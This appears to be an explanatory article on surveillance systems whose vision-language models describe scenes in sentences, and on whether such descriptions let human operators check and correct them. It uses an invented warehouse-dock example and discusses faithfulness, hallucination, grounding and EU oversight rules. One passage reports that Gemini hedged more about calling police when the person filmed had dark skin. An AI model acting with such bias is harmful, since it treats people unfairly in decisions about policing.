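# Machine descriptions of scenes as a way for human operators to check and correct AI monitoring systems

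## How a monitoring system turns what it sees into words

Some video monitoring systems report what their cameras show in ordinary sentences. They send the operator, the person who decides how to respond, a line of text such as "two people are climbing the north fence", where an older system would sound a buzzer or display a number. The software that writes these scene descriptions is usually a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and produces text. Most systems also give a verdict, a conclusion about the scene such as "intrusion" or "no threat". The verdict is separate from the description, even when both arrive in one message. Researchers have tried such systems on footage from campus cameras and on videos of real crimes.

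A monitoring system describes scenes in words so that an operator can check and correct the description and add facts that no camera could record. Supporters hold that plain language is the best medium people and machines share. Critics reply that fluent sentences mislead readers, and others accept descriptions only when each statement is linked to the footage behind it.

In an invented example, a camera over a warehouse loading dock records a man holding a long piece of metal beside a door at 2:10 a.m. The system sends the guard the sentence "a man is forcing a door with a crowbar" and the verdict "intrusion". The man is actually a contractor whom the warehouse staff know well, and he is unloading a pipe from his van.

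Machines have described scenes in words for about forty years. In the 1980s researchers wrote programs that described traffic scenes by using rules to match the vehicles' positions over time to verbs. In 2010 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called Mind's Eye, which aimed to build cameras that could recognise and report actions from a list of everyday verbs. Systems for still photographs then worked in two stages (Bernardi, Cakici and colleagues, 2016, *Automatic Description Generation from Images*). Detectors identified the objects, their attributes and the type of scene, and then a sentence template or a simple statistical model of word order combined these labels into a sentence. Such a system could mention only what was on its lists. Around 2015 researchers began using neural networks to write the sentences, producing each word from the image and the words before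 it. Many systems still relied on detectors for some years. Nguyen (2022), in *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans*, noted that the best captioning methods still took their visual input from object detectors, whose detections could be incorrect. Today's vision-language models need no fixed list, and they follow instructions in ordinary language.

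### From frame to alert

A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 90,000 an hour, and a vision-language model is too slow to describe them all. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Cerberus*, timed one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 8.48 seconds for ten frames. An ordinary object detector took 0.43 seconds on the same graphics card. Their system, also called Cerberus, therefore runs two fast filters before the vision-language model.

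The first filter detects movement. It subtracts each frame from the one before, averages the change over all the pixels, and drops the frame if the average is below a threshold. It therefore drops frames of an empty dock. On two sets of campus surveillance video, the filter kept more than 99.8% of the abnormal frames. When the contractor starts to move, the average rises above the threshold and the frame is kept, with a red circle or square drawn around the moving part to direct the later models to it.

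The second filter uses CLIP, a network that turns pictures and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) so that a picture lies close to a sentence that fits it. Cerberus holds two sets of sentences. One states what is normal at this particular place, and a language model works it out beforehand from ordinary footage. The other consists of 339 general action labels from a public dataset. CLIP finds the five sentences nearest to the frame and computes a score:

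S = Σ w · sim(frame, sentence), where w is +1 for a rule about normal behaviour and −1 for a general action label.

The filter gives high scores to frames that look like normal dock activity and drops them. It passes low-scoring frames on to be described. In an early trial, a CLIP filter of this kind discarded over half the frames and kept more than 95% of the abnormal ones. An event usually lasts many frames, so the system can lose a few and still catch it. But the system never describes the frames it drops, so operators can't discover a wrongly dropped frame by reading the descriptions.

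When 1% of frames were abnormal, Zheng and colleagues ran the whole chain at about 58 frames a second. A competing system that has a model describe the frames without such filters runs at 0.4 frames a second. Their chain reached 97% of that system's detection score.

The next stage is the vision-language model, which in most designs has three parts. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one from the Chinese retailer JD.com. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors. A projection layer converts those vectors into the kind that a language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the picture and the written instruction as a single sequence. Yao and colleagues took the encoder and the language model from existing open models and trained the projection layer from scratch.

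The language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and adds one to the text. The probabilities depend on both the picture and the words already written. If the model has written "a man is forcing a door with a", those words alone make "crowbar" likely to come next, even if the grey streak in the man's hands is something else.

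Systems differ in how they turn the model's output into an alert. Cerberus compares the finished caption with its rules. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for police investigators that takes one frame a second and asks the model a closed question, such as whether the frame shows fighting. The software sorts each reply into Yes, No or Unclear and gives it a confidence score, calculated by taking the highest probability at each token of the short reply and averaging these values. A Yes with a score above a set threshold becomes an alert, and the software logs the frame, its time, the question and the answer so that an officer can go back to the original footage. Cavasin and colleagues warn against treating the score as the probability that a crime occurred. It measures how concentrated the model's token probabilities were, and they can be concentrated on a wrong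 answer.

### When a live system speaks

If the dock camera produced a sentence every second, the guard would get 28,800 of them in an eight-hour shift, so a live system also needs a way to determine when to send a message.

The simplest method is polling, in which a timer outside the model prompts it at intervals to check whether there is anything to report. Yao and colleagues found, from public documentation, that the software behind ByteDance's assistant Doubao works this way. During a video call, the server only stores incoming frames until the application triggers an analysis. An event that occurs between two polls is not reported until the next one.

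Newer systems determine when to respond as they process the video. *OmniPro* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, sorts the methods into three groups. In some, the language model produces a special token that means "stay silent" or "respond". Others attach a small separate classifier that makes this choice at every time step, and a few rely on an outside signal, such as a sudden change in the picture. *IPIBench* (2026) traces the token method back to VideoLLM-online, a model that reused the token that normally ends a text to mean that there was nothing to say.

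Once a second, the JD.com model outputs tokens that signal silence, a reply, or a request to pass a hard question to a larger model in the background. Silence is the right output for nearly every second of any video, so a model trained without adjustment drifts towards never speaking. To counter this, Yao and colleagues cut the weight of continued silence in the training objective to 0.4 and raised the weight of starting a reply to 1.5. For the alert examples, they also checked every second between the request and the alert, and discarded the example if the target had already appeared, so that the model would learn the first moment of an event.

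The system keeps only the most recent stretch of video as image data and stores everything older as text summaries that it wrote itself. If the guard asks at three o'clock about the man at ten past two, the system may base its answer on a summary that mentions a crowbar, with no images left in its live memory to check whether there was one.

Commercial products are moving the same way. Yao and colleagues reported that Gemini's video call responded only to questions, but by November 2026 *Beyond Answering* (2026) listed Gemini Live and Qwen3.8-Omni among the systems that let users define what to watch for.

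So far these systems often respond when they should stay silent. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,060 tasks over 812 videos, including 69 in which the event the user asked about never happens and the system should stay silent throughout. The JD.com system responded in 89.9% of those. Qwen3-VL-8B, polled once a second, scored 77.8 out of 100 for timing but 10.9 for staying silent when it should. The hardest items paired a real event with a look-alike from the same video, which is another form of the pipe-and-crowbar problem, and no system with downloadable weights passed a third of them. The task is also hard for people. Volunteers who answered during live playback scored 53.6 overall, compared with 44.6 for Claude Sonnet 5, which was too slow to keep up with a live feed. Sports clips are the largest group in the collection, so the false-alarm rate at a loading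 dock could be quite different.

### Two routes to a verdict

The message on the guard's screen does not show how the system arrived at "intrusion". Broadly, there are two ways.

```
DESCRIPTION-BASED VERDICT
footage → description → comparison with rules → verdict → operator

AFTER-THE-FACT DESCRIPTION
footage → detector or score → verdict → operator
footage (and perhaps the verdict) → description → operator
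```

A description-based verdict is one that the system computes from the text of the description, so changing the text can change the verdict. Cerberus works this way. Its last stage has no access to the picture. A text model turns the caption into a vector, compares it with the rules and action labels, and recomputes the score S from the result. Replacing "forcing a door with a crowbar" with "unloading a pipe from a van" changes the score, quite possibly enough to cross the threshold. The verdict can't use anything that the caption left out, so if the caption doesn't mention the van, a rule about vans can't count in the contractor's favor.

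A model writes an after-the-fact description once the system has already reached its verdict without it. *Transformer-Driven Multimodal Fusion for Explainable Suspiciousness Estimation in Visual Surveillance* (Yadav and Kumar, 2025) presents a system that could supply such a verdict. Separate networks detect suspicious objects, classify facial expressions and classify body language, and another network combines their outputs into a suspiciousness score without using any text. A vendor could easily add a vision-language model that captions every high-scoring clip. The guard would then receive a message that looked exactly like one from Cerberus, but editing the caption would not change the score.

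Zheng and colleagues contrast a two-step pipeline, in which one model describes the video and another reasons about the description, with a single-step design, in which one large model both describes the video and reports whether anything is wrong. A language model writes from left to right, so the description cannot have influenced a verdict that comes before it. When the description comes first, the verdict may draw on the description, the image vectors, or both, and a reader cannot tell from the output how much each contributed. Finding out requires an experiment, such as altering the description and checking whether the verdict changes with it.

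### What can be right or wrong about a sentence

Accuracy is how well a description matches the scene. "A man is forcing a door with a crowbar" is right about the man and the door, but the crowbar and the forcing are hallucinations, the field's term for statements that the image or video does not support. A description can also leave out something in the scene that matters to the operator, which is called an omission. If the van stands in full view with the contractor's name on its side, the sentence omits it. Omissions are harder to spot than hallucinations because there is no wrong word for the reader to notice.

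Faithfulness is how well a description or explanation reflects what actually produced the verdict. A description can have either faithfulness or accuracy without the other. Suppose the system computed its verdict from a sentence that mistook a pipe for a crowbar, and the word "crowbar" raised the score enough to trigger the alarm. The sentence is wrong about the dock, but the guard can learn from it why the alarm went off. Suppose instead that the alarm came from a score that rises whenever anyone stands at the dock after midnight, and that a model afterwards wrote "a man is unloading a pipe from a van". That sentence is accurate but has nothing to do with the alarm, so the guard is left wondering why a delivery counts as an intrusion. Even when the verdict is computed from a description, the guard can inspect the process only from the text onwards and cannot see why the model wrote "crowbar"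 when it processed those particular pixels.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is accurate or faithful. Someone who has never met the contractor would find a crowbar at a warehouse door at two in the morning more plausible than a pipe delivery, even though the pipe delivery is the true explanation.

The guard can check the sentence against the footage by opening the clip and looking for the crowbar, which turns out to be two metres of pipe. Visual grounding speeds this up by linking a statement to the region of the image or the stretch of video that supports it, so clicking on "crowbar" would draw a box around the object in the man's hands. A guard who skips the clip and calls the police because of the sentence shows over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong.

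A guard can correct a description by replacing the part that is wrong, such as changing "crowbar" to "pipe" and "forcing" to "unloading". If the system bases its verdict on the description, it can then recompute the score, and the alarm may clear. The same edit changes only the log when the system writes the description after reaching its verdict. In both designs, the edit can help prevent a repeat of the alarm only if the builders gave the system a way to use it in later verdicts.

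Adding context means supplying a fact that the footage cannot contain, for example that this contractor delivers on Tuesday nights and has permission to use the door. Zheng and colleagues' Cerberus system lets a supervisor add such facts by typing in a rule, such as one that permits cycling by day and forbids it at night. The system uses this rule alongside those it derived from footage. Two guards on the same site would hardly need to mention the Tuesday delivery because it is part of their common ground, which is what both parties to a conversation know and know that they share. The camera system does not have this information until somebody enters it.

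### Why a person is in the loop

The most obvious reason is that models make mistakes. Cavasin and colleagues had people label 5,909 frames from crime videos and compared the labels with the answers of four small open models. The most cautious, Qwen2.5-VL, caught only 25% of the frames in which the labellers saw signs of the crime in question, and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the frames in which they saw none. InstructBLIP, an older model, caught 95% and wrongly flagged 82%. On fifty ordinary videos, Qwen2.5-VL flagged 0.07% of frames. At one frame a second, that is two or three false flags an hour for each question asked about each camera's footage. Larger and newer models should do better, but an image can't show whether the contractor has permission to be at the door. In this tool, a flag only selects a frame for an officer to judge.

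European Union law will also require human oversight of some of these systems. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to systems that the act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a known face in camera footage, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article does not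 require a description in words or set a test of whether an explanation is faithful. A dock camera that identifies people by their faces is much more likely to be classed as high-risk than one that only reports intruders, which may well fall outside those classes.

None of this applies yet. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the high-risk uses in its Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, moved that to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in the regulated products under Annex I is now 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, one reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards; the bodies responsible had missed two deadlines and had published only one standard by October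 2026. The amended law also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private warehouse that installs a face-recognising camera system in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design could keep using it without Article 14 ever applying.

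## The case for plain language as the common medium

Supporters of machine descriptions argue that guards need output they can understand. A vision-language model represents the loading dock at 2:10 a.m. as a set of vectors, and an older detector reduces it to a score. Neither gives a guard much help in deciding whether to call the police. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the defence contractor Raytheon, calls the hidden layers of a neural network "abstract statistical transformations" that people struggle to interpret. One common aid is a saliency map, an image whose bright areas mark the pixels that contributed most to the result. The team made such maps for a network that counted the engines on aircraft in satellite photographs. Some maps highlighted the wings, tail and engines, as an analyst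 would hope, but others highlighted a single wing or the edge of the picture. The researchers assume, rather than show, that operators who know their own field but not AI prefer explanations built from familiar concepts.

A sentence makes a claim that a guard can check against the footage. A suspicion score of 0.83 can't be checked this way, because it doesn't describe anything visible at the dock. If the system instead reports that "a man is forcing a door with a crowbar", anyone who opens the clip can find out whether that is true. If it is false, the guard can correct it in the same medium by typing "that's a pipe, not a crowbar", whereas there is no equivalent way to reply to a saliency map. The guard can also add facts the footage doesn't show, such as that the man is a contractor who delivers on Tuesdays and is allowed to use that door.

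The psychologist Susan Brennan (1998) points out in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that language lets people do things they can hardly do by pointing and clicking. They can deny something, talk about all or none of a set, distinguish an individual from a kind, and refer to things outside the here and now. The guard's correction needs all four. It denies that there is a crowbar, covers every Tuesday, applies to this contractor rather than to contractors in general, and depends on an arrangement that somebody made weeks ago.

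*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) treats the exchange between person and machine as a two-way conversation. Explainability covers what the machine tells the person, and tellability covers what the person tells the machine. In *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams*, Braines, Cerutti and colleagues (2020) apply this to military coalitions, whose members often have to work with unfamiliar machines. The explanations let people judge how far to trust the machines, and the people watch events and choose which local facts the machines need.

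Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Is a Process* that natural language is the best common medium because people know it better than any other set of symbols, though they concede that other shared codes could in principle work. Natural language already has labels for the categories people use, and a machine has to map its own categories onto those labels before it can cooperate with people. A cluster of similar vectors may not match any distinction that people make, while a word like "crowbar" marks one that matters to a guard.

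### Presenting, accepting and repairing

The theory behind much of this work comes from research on how people talk to each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) observe that adding a sentence to the common ground takes more than uttering it. In the presentation phase, one person offers an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. She checks by repeating "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. Alan succeeds in asking his question only after this exchange. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, and it ends when both people believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

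At the dock, the system's alert is a presentation, and the guard may be in any of the four states in which Clark and Brennan place a listener: the guard may not have noticed the alert, may have noticed it without reading it, may have read it without working out which door it refers to, or may have understood it. Speakers look for positive evidence of understanding, such as an "uh huh", a reply that fits, or unbroken attention, and do not take silence as proof. A monitoring system that offers only a "dismiss" button collects very weak evidence, because a guard who has read the alert and rejected it presses the same button as one who has not read it.

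A listener gives stronger evidence of understanding by offering an alternative description. In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan quote, one speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park and the other asks whether that means Joe Wright. The guard can do the same by typing "you mean the plumber with the pipe?" This shows which man the guard has picked out and corrects the system's description of what the man is holding. The system could complete the repair by offering a new sentence, "a man is unloading a pipe from a van", for the guard to accept.

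People also try to limit the total work both sides do, so speakers prefer to repair their own mistakes, since a correction from the listener usually takes extra turns. When speakers are unsure of a word, they often say it with a questioning tone and pause for the other person to confirm or replace it. A monitoring system could easily imitate this by writing "a man is holding a long metal object, possibly a crowbar", which would draw the guard's attention to the doubtful word.

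The medium affects how much effort this takes. As with an email, the system can revise a written alert before sending it, and the guard can reread it. But if the guard is on patrol and reads it ten minutes later, a question back to the system may come too late to help. Clark and Brennan expect people to take more care over a message before sending it when they can't rely on the other side to repair it in time. How precise the alert needs to be also depends on its purpose. A vague sentence may do for the night log, but a guard about to report a burglary needs to know exactly what the man is holding.

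Grounding, however, only establishes that two parties have understood each other. A guard can understand and accept the crowbar sentence even though it is false. The theory describes how a repair proceeds once somebody has noticed a problem, and to notice this one, the guard must either look at the footage or already know the contractor. Brennan also reserves the term "common ground" for people, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge, and uses "shared context" for a person and a computer.

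Brennan also doubts that language is enough on its own. One student typed a polite request for books by Octavia Butler into a library database because its prompt had contained the word "please", and the software rejected the request as an invalid command. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had argued that computers can display information a thousand times faster than people can type, so it makes more sense to let people choose from what is on the screen. Brennan replies that clicking works well because every action has an immediate, visible result, which is the kind of evidence grounding requires. Designers can build the same kind of feedback into language systems. A speech interface that has misheard "read" as "delete" should request confirmation before it acts, but confirming every command is tiresome, so she proposes varying the feedback with how serious a mistake would likely be.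 On that principle, a dock system would get the guard's confirmation before calling the police but not before logging a passing fox.

### Controlled English

Researchers at Cardiff University and IBM spent years building conversational systems for surveillance and emergency work, partly with money from the US Army and the British Ministry of Defence. In *Conversational Sensing*, Preece, Gwilliams and colleagues (2014) describe gathering information at the edge of a network as a conversation among people and machines. The team built its systems around Controlled English, a subset of English with a restricted grammar and vocabulary. Software can process its sentences unambiguously, and people can still read them.

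In *Human-Machine Conversations to Support Mission-Oriented Information Provision*, Preece, Braines and colleagues (2013) describe an invented mission in which a soldier texts in a report of a suspicious black car. The software turns the report into a Controlled English statement that begins "there is a vehicle named v01253 that has 'black saloon car' as description", adds the colour and number plate, and prompts the soldier to confirm or edit it. A second program then looks up the plate in a database and finds that it is linked to a wanted man. Anyone who receives this finding can send a "why" request, and the reply lists the facts behind it: the man is on the wanted list, the database links him to that plate, and the car carries it. Because full Controlled English is long-winded, the analyst at headquarters gets a shortened version and can request the rest.

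The program's reply to "why" is faithful, as few explanations are, because it consists of the sentences from which the program drew its conclusion. The verdict rests entirely on the soldier's report, so it is only as reliable as that report.

Operators can also use plain language to give information to the machine. In *Conversational Control Interface to Facilitate Situational Understanding in a City Surveillance Setting*, Harborne, Braines and colleagues define tellability as how easily a user can put new information into a system while it is running. Their system held a list of London's public traffic cameras and the roads each one could show, along with a rule that a camera that can show a road in a region can show that region. In their scenario, a user knows that a certain camera also has an indirect view of a second road, which the official list leaves out. The user types this in, and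 the next request to see the region brings up the extra camera. This required no retraining, whereas Harborne and colleagues note that adding a new category to a deep learning system often requires an engineer and a wait. However, they used pre-generated data instead of live detections, and the typed fact concerned where a camera pointed. The scenario therefore shows that a typed fact can change later answers at once, but it doesn't show that a typed correction can fix a vision model's mistake about what is in the picture.

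New users managed the format fairly well. In an experiment reported in *SHERLOCK* (Preece, Webberley and colleagues, 2017), 74% of users with almost no training typed sentences that the software could interpret and that addressed their tasks. A change meant to get users to interact more with the machine did not improve their performance. *Conversational Services for Multi-Agency Situational Understanding* (Preece and Braines, 2017) describes field exercises from 2014 onwards in which teams followed large events through social media and reports from the ground, but testing the software was only a secondary aim.

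Supporters of plain language disagree about whether to restrict it. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, see Controlled English as a sensible compromise between fixed commands and open conversation, but warn that it may be brittle in new situations. If nobody has defined "pipe", for example, the guard can't mention one without first adding the concept. Blaha and colleagues explicitly mean ordinary language, not a controlled version. Vision-language models have since made ordinary language practical in both directions. Unlike Controlled English, though, they don't guarantee that a sentence they produce has only one meaning or that they use it in their reasoning.

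### Transparency in both directions

Barnes and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory mostly study software that plans routes and assigns robots. They describe three levels of transparency for the operator: what the software plans to do, why, and what outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood. In experiments on defending a perimeter, supporting infantry and routing convoys, operators who received more of this information were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. Their trust stayed level or rose, even when the information showed the software's limits. For the dock, the three levels might be "I am about to alert the police", "because a man is forcing a door", and "he will probably be inside within a minute".

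These experiments support giving operators reasons and uncertainty, but they don't show that this information should be in prose. Barnes and colleagues illustrate the three levels with graphical displays and point out that people often convey spatial relationships more efficiently with graphics than with words. Each trial also involved a separate decision about a fixed situation, while real situations keep changing.

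For that reason they want transparency to run both ways, so that the software can also work from the mission's aims and the operator's role. The operator keeps what they call a privileged loop. If the software has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge and the robot is running late, the operator can raise the weight the software gives to timeliness and look at the new plan, or order a drone instead and have the software assess the consequences. A guard can likewise change what counts as suspicious at the dock or overrule a single alarm.

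The machine has to work out what the person meant. Barnes and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to put a glass of water down, which does not mean dropping it. A guard's comment that "he's fine" is just as incomplete, since it could apply to this man tonight, to this man every Tuesday, or to anybody carrying a pipe.

### Showing the labels

*Conversation About a Scene*, a specification from the standards body MPAI, takes a more visual approach. A person talks to a machine about objects in front of them both, using speech, facial expression and gesture. The machine separates the scene into objects, transcribes the speech, and uses the gesture to determine which object the person means. It then replies through an animated figure. It also draws the scene from any viewpoint the person chooses and labels every object, so the person can see how the machine has classified each one.

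The labels could spare the guard a round of questions. With "crowbar" written beside the pipe, the guard can see the mistake without asking, and the label is already attached to the object it describes, which supporters of visual grounding value. But a label is only a noun, so it leaves out the claim of forcing, which was the more serious mistake. The workflow that MPAI lists also has no path for the person's words to reach the module that identifies objects, so the guard could not change the label by talking about the crowbar.

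### How people describe images to machines

If operators are to correct machines in words, it matters what they say. NASA studied this in its HINGE project, part of its work on search and rescue with teams of people and drones. *Towards Informing an Intuitive Mission Planning Interface for Autonomous Multi-Asset Teams*, by Le Vie, Last and colleagues, describes a study of 53 volunteers recruited outside a NASA cafeteria in May 2018. The volunteers saw five photographs, each showing one person outdoors, and described each photograph twice, in one sentence each time. Twenty-six spoke their descriptions and 27 typed them. The first time, they were asked to describe what was going on. The second time, they were told that the person had gone missing an hour after the photograph was taken, and were asked for a description that would help find them.

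The first analysis covered one picture of a man walking a dog on a beach. The volunteers largely agreed on what was happening, and 51 of the 53 gave the location, but only 12 mentioned what kind of clothes he wore. When the man was supposed to be missing, 50 of 52 described his clothes, but only nine gave a location or landmark and only 15 gave any hint of his age. The low figure for age surprised the researchers, because searchers use age to predict behaviour. Lost children and elderly people tend to stay put, while others may walk for miles.

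Barrows, Le Vie and colleagues, in *Analyzing Natural Language Context in Human-Machine Teaming using Supervised Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise online and brought the total to 1,605 descriptions. The purpose people were given affected their descriptions far more than whether they typed or spoke. Descriptions of a missing person averaged 4.78 adjectives, compared with 0.94 for descriptions of what was going on. Simple classifiers could tell the two kinds apart about nine times in ten, and the team planned to use them to alert users whose descriptions had too little detail. The team also wanted the machine to draw a picture from each description so that users could see how it had interpreted their words. They had no suitable collection of pictures of people, so they tested the idea on pictures of birds.

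HINGE is relevant to what guards tell the system, although it did not involve surveillance or correcting a machine's mistakes. People fit a description to its purpose and leave out what seems unimportant or obvious. A guard who types "it's only the plumber" has told a colleague everything necessary, but the system would still need to prompt for the man's name, the days he comes, and the door he may use.

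### Understanding as a process

Blaha and colleagues propose treating understanding as an activity that continues for as long as people and machines work together, rather than as something a machine either has or lacks. A system can pass a test and then fail when someone words the question a little differently, just as an image classifier can change its answer when someone adds a little noise to a picture. They therefore propose to keep probing understanding with questions, since both right and wrong answers help show where people can rely on the machine.

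They draw on a distinction between two kinds of failure. In a non-understanding, the listener notices the problem and can ask about it, as when the guard can't tell which door the alert refers to. A misunderstanding goes unnoticed at the time, as in the crowbar case, where the sentence is clear and the guard has no reason to query it. People can tolerate some misunderstandings in ordinary conversation because later turns tend to reveal them, but an alarm may lead to a police call before there is any further exchange.

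The guard would therefore have to ask questions even when nothing seems wrong, such as "what is he holding?" or "is the door moving?" An answer that contradicts the first sentence would be a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that already has "crowbar" in its text is more likely to write the word again.

### What the case assumes

The argument for plain language depends on four assumptions. The text has to be accurate enough that the guard doesn't need to correct every sentence, or the guard would be better off watching the video. The text also has to be linked to the verdict, which after-the-fact descriptions are not. The reader has to be attentive and able to spot a mistake, which is why researchers have tested whether people can find a robot's failures from its written account. Finally, the guard's typed corrections have to change the current verdict and, when they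 state a lasting fact, later verdicts too.

Controlled English provides both the link and the means of correction, because the software reasons from the same sentences that people read and edit, but it doesn't make the original report accurate. A vision-language model can describe far more of the scene, but its builders have to establish the link and the means of correction separately. The assumptions can also conflict, because as the text becomes more accurate, the guard finds mistakes less often and seems to have less reason to keep checking.

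## The case that fluent descriptions mislead

Sceptics accept that a guard can read a sentence more easily than a suspicion score, but they doubt that the sentence is as informative as it seems. They make four separate arguments, and if one does not apply to a system, the others still may.

### True descriptions that don't explain the alarm

A caption added after an alarm can be true without explaining the alarm. For example, a detector might raise the alarm because someone is near the dock door after midnight, while the caption reads "a man is carrying a long metal object". A guard who receives both in one message will probably take the caption as the reason for the alarm and conclude that the system reacts to tools. The guard may then wrongly expect it to ignore an empty-handed visitor.

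Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility. Their example is a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people, which pushes it to produce text that sounds like a human explanation but does not make that text faithful. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached explanation shows how the model reached it.

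Reading an explanation carefully doesn't show whether it is faithful to how the model reached its decision, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. The guard can compare the caption with the clip, but that tests only whether the caption is accurate. Researchers also confuse accuracy with faithfulness. *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses two language models to grade the "faithfulness" of explanations by comparing them with a reference description of the video. The graders get no information about how the system reached its decision, so their grades can't measure faithfulness.

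In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), the same two researchers call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. A system built to convince users serves a different goal from theirs, which is to find out whether they should believe it.

The argument that a description can be accurate but unfaithful is conceptual and needs no experiment, though only tests can show how often this happens in a given system. It applies mainly to descriptions produced after the system has reached its verdict. The surveillance system Cerberus instead computes its verdict from a caption, so the wording does affect the score. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want someone to check this, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that designers have to prove.

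The best reply is that an explanation can be useful without being faithful to the system's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn nothing about its reasoning from the highlights, but they would make better decisions because the punctuation would make them suspicious of wrong answers. Similarly, the description "a man is unloading a pipe from a van" helps the guard dismiss a false alarm, whatever set it off. But it helps much less if the guard wants to stop the alarm from recurring or to know what the system is likely to miss.

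Jacovi and Goldberg also concede that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since every explanation simplifies. They propose judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness scores across a small sample of language models. But those models were explaining their own answers to text questions, so the result is weak evidence about a caption attached to another network's decision.

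### Errors without warning signs

People judge a statement partly by how the speaker delivers it. A colleague who isn't sure what the man at the dock is holding will hesitate, or say "some sort of bar". A vision-language model writes just as smoothly when the picture is unclear. "A man is forcing a door with a crowbar" reads the same whether the crowbar is in plain view or is a grey streak. The sceptics conclude that fluent text removes the cues that help readers notice mistakes.

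*Trust in Vision-Language Models* (Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with eight people at a Berlin university. In each pair, one participant watched short household clips and read written descriptions of them to a blindfolded partner, who answered questions about what had happened. The pairs then put the same questions to two models. GPT-4o, which had only the written description, got 75% right. Video-LLaMA, a small open model that also received the video, got about 30% right. Its failures were often obvious. It described a plate as being on the table while the person was still holding it, and it sometimes repeated one sentence over and over. Participants came to distrust it, and they found GPT-4o's answers more believable even when those answers were wrong.

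GPT-4o was right more often, which justified some of that belief, so the workshop can't separate the effect of fluency from the effect of accuracy. It also involved only eight people. Larger studies are scarce. *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* (Chiatti, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on the subject and found that few involved users. Unlike the argument about faithfulness, this one needs experiments showing that people miss more errors when the text is fluent.

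The obvious remedy is to have the system write "possibly a crowbar" when the evidence is weak. Some models can show this kind of caution. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) tested how sixteen language models investigated incidents using the phone, bank and number-plate records of a simulated city. Most named people whom the records did not implicate, but a few of the strongest abstained when the evidence was insufficient.

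A hedge helps only if it appears more often when the system is likely to be wrong. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, asked models whether home-camera videos showed a crime. Google's Gemini 1.0 was noncommittal in 88% of its responses to videos with a crime and 92% of its responses to videos without one, so a reader would have learned almost nothing from the hedging. When asked whether to call the police, Gemini was also more likely to hedge if the person in the video had dark skin, even after the researchers controlled for what the person was doing.

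### What the description leaves out

Any frame from the dock contains far more than a sentence can report, so the model selects only a few facts. If it leaves out a van, a guard reading the description can hardly notice the omission.

Better models will be better at choosing what to describe, but they will still have to leave details out, because a complete description would take longer to read than the clip takes to watch. This part of the argument is conceptual, but measurement is needed to find out how often a missing fact matters and how often readers notice that it is missing.

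Fluent descriptions may mislead even people who can see the video. For *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) built a test set from 27 British police body-camera recordings. Two models drafted a list of events for each recording, and two people corrected the lists against the video and audio. Mustafa and Husain warn that the annotators may have overlooked events the models had not proposed and adopted the models' interpretations, especially of force, restraint, and who did what to whom. Nobody annotated the raw footage first or counted the corrections, so the size of any effect is unknown. A guard who reads only the text is less able to catch such errors than the annotators were, because he has no video to check it against.

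Mustafa and Husain want people to be able to trace every claim in a police record to the footage and contest it, so their system attaches a start and end time to each event. If the system leaves out an event, the record has no entry for people to trace or contest.

Human colleagues also leave out what seems unimportant or obvious when they report a scene. But a colleague at the warehouse shares background knowledge with the guard and would probably know to mention a van with a contractor's name on it. Different colleagues also overlook different things, but if a company runs one model on all its cameras, the same kind of omission could recur at every site.

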